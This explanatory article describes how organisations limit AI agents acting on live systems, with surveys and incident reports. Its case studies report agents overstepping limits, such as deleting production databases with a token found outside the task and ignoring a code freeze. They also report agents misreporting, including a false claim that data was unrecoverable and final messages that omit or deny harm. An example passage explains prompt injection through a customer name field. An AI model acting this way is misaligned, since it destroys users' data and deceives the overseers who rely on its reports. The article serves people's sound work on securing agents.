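# Why organisations restrict what AI agents may do on live systems

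## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on a live system?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions, such as searching files, querying a database, restarting a server or editing a program. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write software. Some of this work affects production, the live systems that customers and staff depend on. A mistake there can stop payments or destroy records, so many organisations let an agent change production only after a person has approved the change. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from five countries go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

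### The agent's cycle of actions

A simple chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent runs in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. "Plans" here means producing output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

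The language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, picks out a request in that text, such as "run this query", carries it out, and returns the result to the model as text. Because requests pass through the harness before anything happens, a company can add a checkpoint there that holds a request until someone approves it. But a single request can contain a whole script, so the checkpoint may treat thousands of database changes as one item.

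Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. An engineer can read all of a workflow's steps before it runs, but can't do the same for an agent, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where no one can predict the number of steps, and warns that their errors can compound from one step to the next. Developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. One successful test run is weak evidence of how an agent will act next time, because the same instruction can lead to different actions.

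### Production, staging and access

Engineers try out changes in staging, a copy of production for testing. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter written before companies used AI agents, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google recommend giving the test environment its own credentials, so that a botched test cannot overwrite production data or bring down a live service. The separate credentials matter at least as much as the separate copy, because a program that runs in staging but holds a production key can still reach production. A decent test environment costs money, and Barrett and colleagues expect people who lack one to test on the live system instead.

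An AI agent usually acts on a live system through an access token, a digital key that lets software act with a given set of permissions. The system checks whether the token permits an action, but it generally cannot check whether the action makes sense. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the permissions that its task needs, which limits the blast radius, the damage one wrong action can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that attackers can steal tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

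### Change control and the second person

Change control is an organisation's set of rules for proposing, reviewing, testing, recording and reversing changes to production. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a version, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. It covers upgrades, changes to settings and operating procedures, unscheduled changes, and repairs of security flaws.

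In *Deploying Code*, another chapter by Google engineers, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues describe the usual process for releasing software. An engineer submits the code to a system that keeps every version, a colleague reviews it, and automated systems then build, test and deploy it. Spradlin and colleagues want configuration to be handled the same way, and complain that engineers who would never release unreviewed code may release an unreviewed setting without hesitation.

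A faster way to act on a live system is to type a command or run a short script directly against it, which anyone with a sufficiently powerful access token can do. Barrett and colleagues ask readers to consider how many of the commands they type during an outage are one typo away from making it worse. The records also tend to be poor, since a log entry may show that someone opened a session but little of what they did in it. An agent runs an unregulated script when it writes and runs a command or short program without the review and testing that other changes get.

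Companies had a second person check changes long before machines wrote any of them. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (Borg is the system that runs the company's software across its data centres), most of the company's source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An automatic check can then stop a program from starting in production if it breaks the review rules, even if the person starting it otherwise has the authority to do so. The aim is to limit what anyone can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of an account or has received access by accident. Barrett and colleagues add that a second person catches mistakes, the approvals leave a trail for later investigations, and customers like to know that no single employee can alter the service.

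Most of this carries over to agents, since they make mistakes and outsiders can steal their tokens. Deterrence carries over badly because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation cannot usefully threaten an agent with dismissal, and an agent can also act faster than a human reviewer can follow. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, similarly report that respondents to a US government inquiry into agent security widely agreed that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

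Two-person review already had weaknesses. Reviewers approve changes they do not understand, and a junior engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager. Google lets engineers override its two-person check during an outage if they justify it in writing, and the system notifies the security team. Outages are also when a tired engineer would most like to hand the problem to an agent.

### Degrees of autonomy

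Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person's approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do sums has high autonomy if it runs all day unattended. If they are right, a company does not have to loosen its rules just because models improve.

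Researchers have proposed many scales of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Labels are not consistent across scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows that "collaborator" refers to the AI at level 3 of one scale and to the user at level 2 of another. Four degrees are enough for work on production systems.

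At the lowest level, the agent only suggests commands. An engineer decides whether to run them with her own credentials, so the agent needs no token that can change anything. One level up, the agent holds such a token but can't act until a person approves, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop review. Cognizant, an IT services company, uses this arrangement for some of its internal agents. Its chief AI officer explains in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that a person must sign off on any transaction these agents initiate.

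As trust grows, Cognizant moves to human-on-the-loop monitoring, where the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. Its software flags unusual transactions. Monitoring requires tools, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions live monitoring, alerts, logs and some means of halting the agent. At the highest degree of autonomy, the agent acts alone. In Feng and colleagues' account, the user of such an agent has activity logs and an emergency off-switch but cannot steer it. A watched agent can be close to acting alone, because a person with no time to step in adds little, and a deletion can finish in under a second.

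An agent can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. For instance, it may read files on its own but delete them only after approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. They want it required for system resets and the deletion of critical records. According to Feng and colleagues, how an agent could reliably recognise that an action is consequential is an open problem.

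### An example: the failing billing job

Suppose a company charges 48,000 subscribers every night. The billing job works through them in batches, and stops if a batch contains more invoices than subscriptions. One night it stops with 31,000 customers charged and 17,000 still to go. The engineer on call asks an agent to find the cause and get the job running. (The company and all its numbers are invented.)

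The agent begins by reading the logs. This changes nothing in production, but it copies their contents, perhaps including customers' names, into the model's input. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the data. The engineer's company could issue a token that gives access only to this job's logs, and mask personal details before the agent gets them. Logs also contain text written by outsiders, such as the name a customer typed when signing up. An outsider can use this text for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads to make it serve someone other than its user. The model receives both the engineer's request and the customer's text as words, and it may follow instructions in the customer's text.

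Next the agent queries the database and finds that yesterday's data import duplicated 400 invoices under new invoice numbers. A read-only token prevents the agent from changing data at this point, but a badly written query could still slow the database for everyone else. The company might therefore also set a time limit on queries or direct the agent to a separate copy of the database.

The agent now writes a script that looks for pairs of invoices with the same customer, amount and date, and deletes one of each pair. It tries the script in staging, where it works. This test can't change anything in production as long as the staging token gives access only to staging. But the staging database holds a few hundred made-up customers with one subscription each. In production, 900 customers pay for two subscriptions at the same price, and the script would delete a valid invoice for each of them.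 A more faithful copy would have exposed the error, but it would have put real customer data in a less protected place.

Both the import program and the invoice data it has already spoiled need repair. The agent can propose a correction to the program and leave it to the normal code review. But if the agent's token permits deletion, it can also run its script directly on the live database and immediately delete 1,300 invoices when it should delete only 400. The company may have a backup, but restoring the entire database would also undo whatever customers have done since the backup was made. The company could give the agent a token that can mark invoices as void but cannot delete them, or it could require approval before the script runs. Approval works better if the engineer sees the number of affected invoices along with the script. She would have to remember the customers with two subscriptions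 to find the fault in the code, but she can see that 1,300 invoices is too many without remembering them.

Last, the agent restarts the billing job. This takes only a command that the engineers use routinely, not a script, but it may be the most harmful action of the night. If the job starts from the beginning, it charges 31,000 people a second time. The company can refund them, but it cannot undo any overdrafts the charges cause. A payment system that rejects a second charge for the same invoice would prevent this. The harm would also be limited if the agent could restart the job only for a small first batch, and a person had to check the result before the rest ran.

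Each of these restrictions has a drawback. An agent acting alone might have sent the bills correctly within minutes. With approvals in place, 17,000 customers stay unbilled until the engineer has read what the agent sends her.

### Three sources of risk

Nobody in this story meant any harm. The agent misjudged what counts as a duplicate and had the permissions to act on its mistake. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which opened the US inquiry, treats harm from an uncompromised model as a separate category from attacks on the model.

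People can also exploit the agent. A customer can enter instructions in the name field, and an employee who isn't allowed to handle invoices can ask an agent that is. NIST counts as attacks both instructions hidden in the data a model reads and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model.

The remaining risk lies in the software around the model, and companies had it before they had agents. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an exploit is a working way of using it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that people know of or use before a fix exists. AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, according to a statement by government agencies of the Five Eyes (the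 intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) quoted in Information Age's *Call to action Five Eyes wants AI in your security stack*. If the program that stores the billing company's logs has a vulnerability, an attacker might steal the agent's token from it without interacting with the model. The engineer who approves the agent's requests might notice a bad deletion or an odd instruction in a log, but she could not stop an attacker who uses the token directly, because no request would reach her.

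## How much freedom do organisations give their agents today?

Researchers who study agents at work mostly find that a person checks what the agent produces. Surveys of executives are harder to interpret because their results conflict. In the summer of 2026, one publisher reported that companies were keeping human approval for production changes, while a software vendor reported that they were giving it up.

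Agent use is growing, at least in big companies. In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations.

In surveys, "agents in production" usually means agents that real users rely on, and such agents may have no power to change production systems. For example, an agent that drafts emails for a salesperson to send counts as "in production" even if it cannot access a live database.

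### What the builders of agents report

The most detailed evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents, and ran an online survey that drew 306 responses. They analysed only the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot.

In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A low step count doesn't guarantee tight control, because it measures how long the agent runs, not what each step can do. The agent in the billing example could read the logs, query the database, delete the invoices and restart the job in four steps. By step count, it would be less free than an agent that reads a thousand documents and can't alter any of them. Pan and colleagues also describe these short runs as static workflows, so some of the systems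 barely qualify as agents under Anthropic's distinction.

Teams in the interviews released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes do less harm there and employees can supervise. Employees are the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers are the main users of 40%. Even the customer-facing systems typically assist an expert, who does the final check of the output. One agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, and another helps software engineers triage incidents.

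Teams restrict their agents mainly because they cannot get them to behave correctly every time. They accept a less capable system so that they can control it. Testing doesn't settle their doubts, because suitable benchmarks are scarce and feedback on mistakes can come late. Three quarters of the teams use no formal benchmarks, and 74% rely mainly on people to judge the agent's work. A newer model can also break a system that worked with the old one, so some teams keep both running. Teams handle security largely by limiting what the agent can do.

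Many of these teams can wait for a person. 66% of the surveyed systems allow response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams have agents that can work in the background. According to the teams, agents that take minutes are still ten times faster than people. A company whose payment page has just gone down would be less willing to wait.

Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They found many of their respondents through professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed are in the Americas. The data are also a year old, and a team that stopped its agent after ten steps in mid-2025 may allow a newer model many more.

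Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, looked more narrowly at software development. They interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies and used a scale with six levels:

- **Level 0:** employees use AI tools that the company has not provided.
- **Level 1:** the company provides AI assistants.
- **Level 2:** agents take on specific, bounded tasks.
- **Level 3:** several agents divide up the work under a person's direction.
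- **Level 4:** agents build complete software from a general description.
- **Level 5:** agents monitor, repair and regenerate software on their own.

Each company's level is the highest one it had built into its regular work. Seven companies were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and one at Level 3. The agents at Level 2 wrote documentation, reviewed code or analysed logs, and no participant described an agent that completed a whole stage of the release process alone. All four Level 2 companies required a person to at least verify the results. One of them, which works under safety regulation, required two people for code review.

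In four of the twelve companies, experiments with agents went further than regular use. One safety-regulated company had agents that broke down malfunction scenarios, rated their severity and drew up a table of requirements. It could not use them for safety work because that requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the agents' output varied from run to run. Participants at other companies complained that agents lacked knowledge scattered across company documents and did badly on in-house programming languages. Rules on confidential data often forced companies to use smaller models on their own machines.

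Tests can catch some faults in code written by an agent, but they cannot establish that the code does what the company intended. Companies therefore still rely on human reviewers to judge that, and the reviewers become a bottleneck as agents produce more code. Even so, one company reported that its code-review agents cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

The study's 16 interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Four of the large companies had only one participant each, who may not know what other departments do. The researchers recruited through professional networks and ended up with people who knew AI well, so their companies may be ahead of the average. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports similar results from a much broader survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey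 covered 1,100 developers and other technologists in 177 countries. Their use of agents at work had risen sharply within a year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

### VentureBeat's surveys of July and August 2026

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations whether they let certain production changes go ahead without human review, based only on automated evaluations, or are building systems to allow this within a year. Automated evaluations are tests that software runs and scores. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the proportion answering yes fell steeply between July and August. The figures below exclude organisations that do not deploy autonomous agents.

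| | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow unreviewed production changes, or are building towards them | 75% | 56% |
| Same answer, final purchasing decision-makers only | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The August figure of 56% includes plans as well as current practice. Of the organisations with agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards allowing them. Among all 140 respondents, including the 16% whose organisations have no autonomous agents, 27% allowed such changes, 20% were building towards them, 35% ruled them out and 2% were unsure. Plumb gives no similar breakdown for July, so the whole fall could have come from companies dropping plans rather than withdrawing permissions they had already given.

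The change could also come from different people answering. Each survey drew its own self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 53% of respondents in August and 44% in July, but Plumb points out that the fall also appears within this group. The samples may still differ in other ways, such as the size of the companies or how long they have used agents. About 118 of the August respondents work for organisations with agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around nine percentage points. The rise from 20% to 42% is statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance and cannot correct for who chooses to respond.

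Another of Plumb's figures adds to this suspicion. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. The August respondents probably came from a different mix of companies, since so many are unlikely to have adopted one supplier's product in a month. Plumb instead takes the rise to mean that companies are buying more automated tests while trusting them less as the sole authority for a release. Machine Learning Times describes an earlier wave in which two-thirds of enterprises allowed or were building towards unreviewed changes, so that share rose to three quarters before it fell to 56%.

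Companies have grounds for caution. Among August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed customers within the past year. Yet in July, the enterprises that had already been hurt by a misleading evaluation were the most likely to remove human review, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. Full trust in automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July, while the share of organisations whose agents or features had passed tests and then failed customers stayed at just under half. Perhaps the companies that move fastest both suffer more failures and remove more approvals.

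Plumb says that the data do not establish a cause for the August fall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay on 12 September, too late to have caused it. Spending plans barely changed. When VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 31% chose human review in July and 30% in August.

### Surveys that suggest more freedom

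JumpCloud, which sells software for managing accounts and devices, reports a change in the opposite direction. In *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, published on the company's website, Krishna (2026) writes that the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk actions in advance fell from 40% to 25% in the six months to July. The share that let agents take such actions with no person involved rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the action. Krishna defines high-risk actions as those that run directly in critical databases, production environments and communication platforms, which is very close to what VentureBeat asked about.

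The two findings can both be true. JumpCloud compares the start of 2026 with the middle, and VentureBeat's figures also moved towards more autonomy until July. Companies may have loosened their rules in the first half of the year and reconsidered in August. But Krishna's article leaves out how many people answered and how JumpCloud chose them, so JumpCloud's figures are weak evidence.

Caylent, a company that sells cloud and AI services built on Amazon's platform, commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to survey 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada. Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* reports that 98% would let agents carry out production changes autonomously under specific conditions, while 2% said that no safeguards would be enough.

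The same leaders were much more cautious about an actual incident. The largest group, 30.5%, wanted the agent to detect the problem and alert a person, who would decide what to do. Another 23.5% wanted the agent to attempt a repair that a person could override, and 8.5% wanted it to handle everything and leave people to review the incident afterwards. Respondents most often named security as the department that holds agents back (54.5%), followed by compliance and risk (48%). Only 16% named engineers.

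In the largest of these surveys, the research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue about five types of AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). For every type, more than half said their teams' systems either act on their own within set rules, with nobody routinely checking them, or complete entire processes without a person's approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59%.

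### Why the answers differ so much

The same policy can count as permissive in one survey and restrictive in another. A company might let its agent correct spelling on the help pages by itself but require a person's approval for every change to a database. It would count as allowing unreviewed production changes in VentureBeat's survey and as requiring human review of high-risk actions in JumpCloud's. Its managers would presumably be among Caylent's 98%. If it also had a chatbot that answered customers without review, it would count as permissive in Vanson Bourne's survey too.

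Caylent's wording is the most likely to produce a yes. The 2% includes only respondents who rejected autonomous changes under all conditions. Leaders could imagine whatever conditions they liked, and the guardrails they wanted included approval gates. Some may have said yes assuming a human would approve the change, which would then not be autonomous.

JumpCloud's 25% figure may leave out some companies that still use human review. The three shares for July add up to 95%, which suggests that each organisation picked the one arrangement that described it best. If so, the 25% would not include a company that checks most high-risk actions automatically but requires a person's approval for deletions, where human review matters most.

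Vanson Bourne's five types include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which usually means software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and entries. Companies have run such software unattended for years. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many companies would let a language model run unattended on a server.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Pan and colleagues asked people who build agents, while the vendors mostly asked executives. An executive may know that company policy requires approval, but not that an engineer gave the agent a token that lets it bypass the policy. Pogorelec makes a similar point about the Vanson Bourne figures, which record what managers believe their teams are running. Caylent's respondents were all exploring agents already, so its survey left out companies that had decided against them.

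Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject. Krishna's warning leads to advice on managing agents' identities and access, which is JumpCloud's line of business. Caylent benefits if leaders believe that better controls are all they need for autonomous operations. This doesn't mean that either company made up its numbers, but a vendor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. For example, Caylent could have led with the 8.5% instead of the 98%.

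### The level and direction of restriction

On 3 December 2026, the consulting and accounting firm EY (2026) released the results of its first survey on trust in agents. It had surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders with the research firm Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that agents did lower-risk internal work at 83% of organisations and customer-facing tasks at 60%. They could make or approve material business decisions at 41%, start financial transactions at 21% and sign contracts at 19%.

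So the share falls as the stakes rise, probably the most reliable pattern in all the surveys. It also appears in older data. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *HBR* (2025) covers a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes, 43% trusted them with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised uses or processes outside the core. The survey's sponsors, Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato, would presumably have preferred more trust, which makes the 6% a little more credible.

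In a separate EY poll of 202 AI decision-makers at large listed US companies, 85% of those using agents said that some systems worked without real-time human involvement. This is compatible with the findings above, because one harmless system per company would be enough to produce that result.

Many organisations have not settled what their agents may do, so an agent's freedom is not always a sign of trust. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026, and only 21% said they had mature governance for agents, which would include clear limits on what an agent may decide alone. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes an IBM survey of 1,667 executives from April to June 2026. In that survey, 73% had identified decisions that need human oversight, but only 61% said that the right to make AI decisions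 was clearly set out and consistently applied. In EY's larger survey, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and the rest may be giving agents more freedom than they intended.

Organisations with tighter controls may also require fewer approvals. In EY's sample, 6% of organisations, or about 105, could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, against 33% of the others. The comparison doesn't show that the controls made them more willing, and EY sells advice on such controls. Still, a company may drop its approval step because it has another way to limit damage, so the share of companies requiring approval is a poor measure of how careful they are.

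It is unclear whether organisations are giving their agents more freedom or less. None of these surveys is known to have asked the same organisations the same question twice. Even a correct figure for the share of companies that allow unreviewed changes would not show how much their agents do. If fewer companies allow such changes but those that do run ten times as many agents, the number of unreviewed changes still goes up.

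Researchers could count those changes from system records, but not from surveys. Anthropic has studied how much its users let agents do, but only in its own products. Pan and colleagues are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could show what agents do between human checks.

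## What goes wrong when an agent runs its own scripts?

AI agents have done most of their known damage without any attacker involved. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. In 72 of the cases that met its criteria, an action the agent chose did real-world harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common harm was lost data. Typically the agent was working on its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

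### How a script gets past change control

An unregulated script bypasses the usual review and testing because it never enters the company's code repository. An agent can write and run one within seconds, and the production system may check only the access token.

A production system may delete a database without any further check, partly because engineers built many of the interfaces that accept such commands for other programs, which someone had usually reviewed already. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the example of Railway, the cloud hosting company he writes for. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out a deletion as soon as it arrived with a valid token, and customers' automated release systems relied on that. People who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. When an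 agent used the API, its deletions also took effect immediately, even though no one had reviewed its script.

Reading a script doesn't always reveal the danger. Wang and colleagues rebuilt many of the incidents offline, including one from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live data. In their version, the harmful command runs the project's tests, which begin by recreating a table of executives. Because a settings file points the tests at the production database, the command wipes 1,206 production records. A person asked to approve this command would see nothing in it about deletion.

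An engineer can usually reverse a bad release by putting the old version back, but can restore deleted data only from a backup, and a script may be able to delete the backups too.

The last check is the harness's request for approval, which developers can switch off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who switched it off because the constant confirmations interrupted their work. Their machines also held credentials for the production databases. During normal debugging, two of their agents deleted tables in production. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had recently created them and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything. But only the agents had checked which tables they were about to delete.

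### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS deleted the company's production database. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder published an account on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

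According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. This required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the production database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

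The next day, a Saturday, customers came to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account matches most of this. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately. The two accounts differ on the token and the backups.

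Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access and that customers cannot limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and steered people towards one with more access than they needed. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion. Crane still has a point about operations, since Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token limited to managing domains.

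Crane believed that Railway kept the backups in the deleted volume and that they were lost with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data, so PocketOS suffered days of disruption but not the permanent loss that the first headlines described. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated 27 April relaying the news from Railway's chief executive to Crane's readers, and reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

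No one has established why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote what many news reports called a confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This fits the facts, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation in front of it, and that agents can tell users what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues compared agents' final messages with their actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

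Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, where the company promises guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments, but the guardrails did not stop this command. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic that might explain why.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had been involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and quotes Amazon's replies. Amazon also published a rebuttal.

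| | Financial Times report | Amazon's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system | An "extremely limited event" affecting one service in one region |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval | Kiro requests authorisation by default |
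| Other incidents | A second outage involved another Amazon AI tool | No second event affected AWS |

(An environment is the set of servers and settings that a service runs on. A role is a set of permissions that AWS gives to a person or program.)

The two versions conflict less than the tone of the dispute suggests. In its statements, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Financial Times did not present the outages as disasters either. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that they were "small but entirely foreseeable".

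We therefore know that AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China, and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The claims that the outage lasted 13 hours and that the agent chose to delete the environment come from four unnamed people. Amazon called the event brief but gave no duration. Amazon's internal review, written after the outage, would be the most useful document, but the company has not published it.

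Users can choose which actions Kiro may take without asking, so its default setting is little evidence of what happened that day. The Financial Times's senior AWS source said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the second outage happened elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS, which suggests that there was an incident of some kind.

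Wang and colleagues tried to recreate the Kiro deletion, and none of the models they tested made the same mistake. They don't take this as evidence against the newspaper's report, because they had to guess what the agent had seen. Public accounts describe the harmful command but include little about the session before it.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

A few weeks later, Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about another part of the company, its online store. The store's website and app had gone down for nearly six hours in early March. Customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 people reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment.

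The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", and listed changes made with generative AI as one of several factors. It did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

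Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. Last Week in AWS, a publication about Amazon's cloud business, ridicules the distinction between an AI tool that writes bad code and one that misleads an engineer. But the distinction matters here because, if Amazon is right, an engineer acted on the tool's advice and no agent ran a script on the retail site. The incident would then be evidence about the quality of AI advice, not about agents with too much freedom.

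The two sides also disagree about whether Amazon introduced new rules. The Financial Times, citing the same briefing note, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers require a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. That wording leaves open whether the rule was new, but Ars Technica's headline, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), presented it as new. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

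Roytburg also cites documents obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, in which the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure wrote that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" when engineers change the site's most critical parts. Such a rule could cover all changes to those parts, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. Amazon's denial would then be literally true even though engineers faced more checks than before. This is only a guess, and without the full documents nobody outside Amazon can tell whether a new sign-off rule took effect.

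### Replit and the Swedish television season

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent still deleted his production database, which, according to Fortune, held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. His confirmation makes this the least disputed of these cases, although Lemkin was experimenting and no large business depended on the result.

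The Swedish case is different because an AI agent may not have been involved. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had erased the whole edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, five weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement (Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* covered the story in English the same day.

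TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that a backup had failed. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

### What the accidents have in common

In both of the well-documented deletions, PocketOS and Replit, the agent had a legitimate task and took a step its user did not want. The same is true of Kiro if the Financial Times is right. By Crane's account, the PocketOS agent met a credential problem during a routine task and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume. An agent that meets an obstacle its instructions don't cover has to decide what to do, and it may choose the most direct route.

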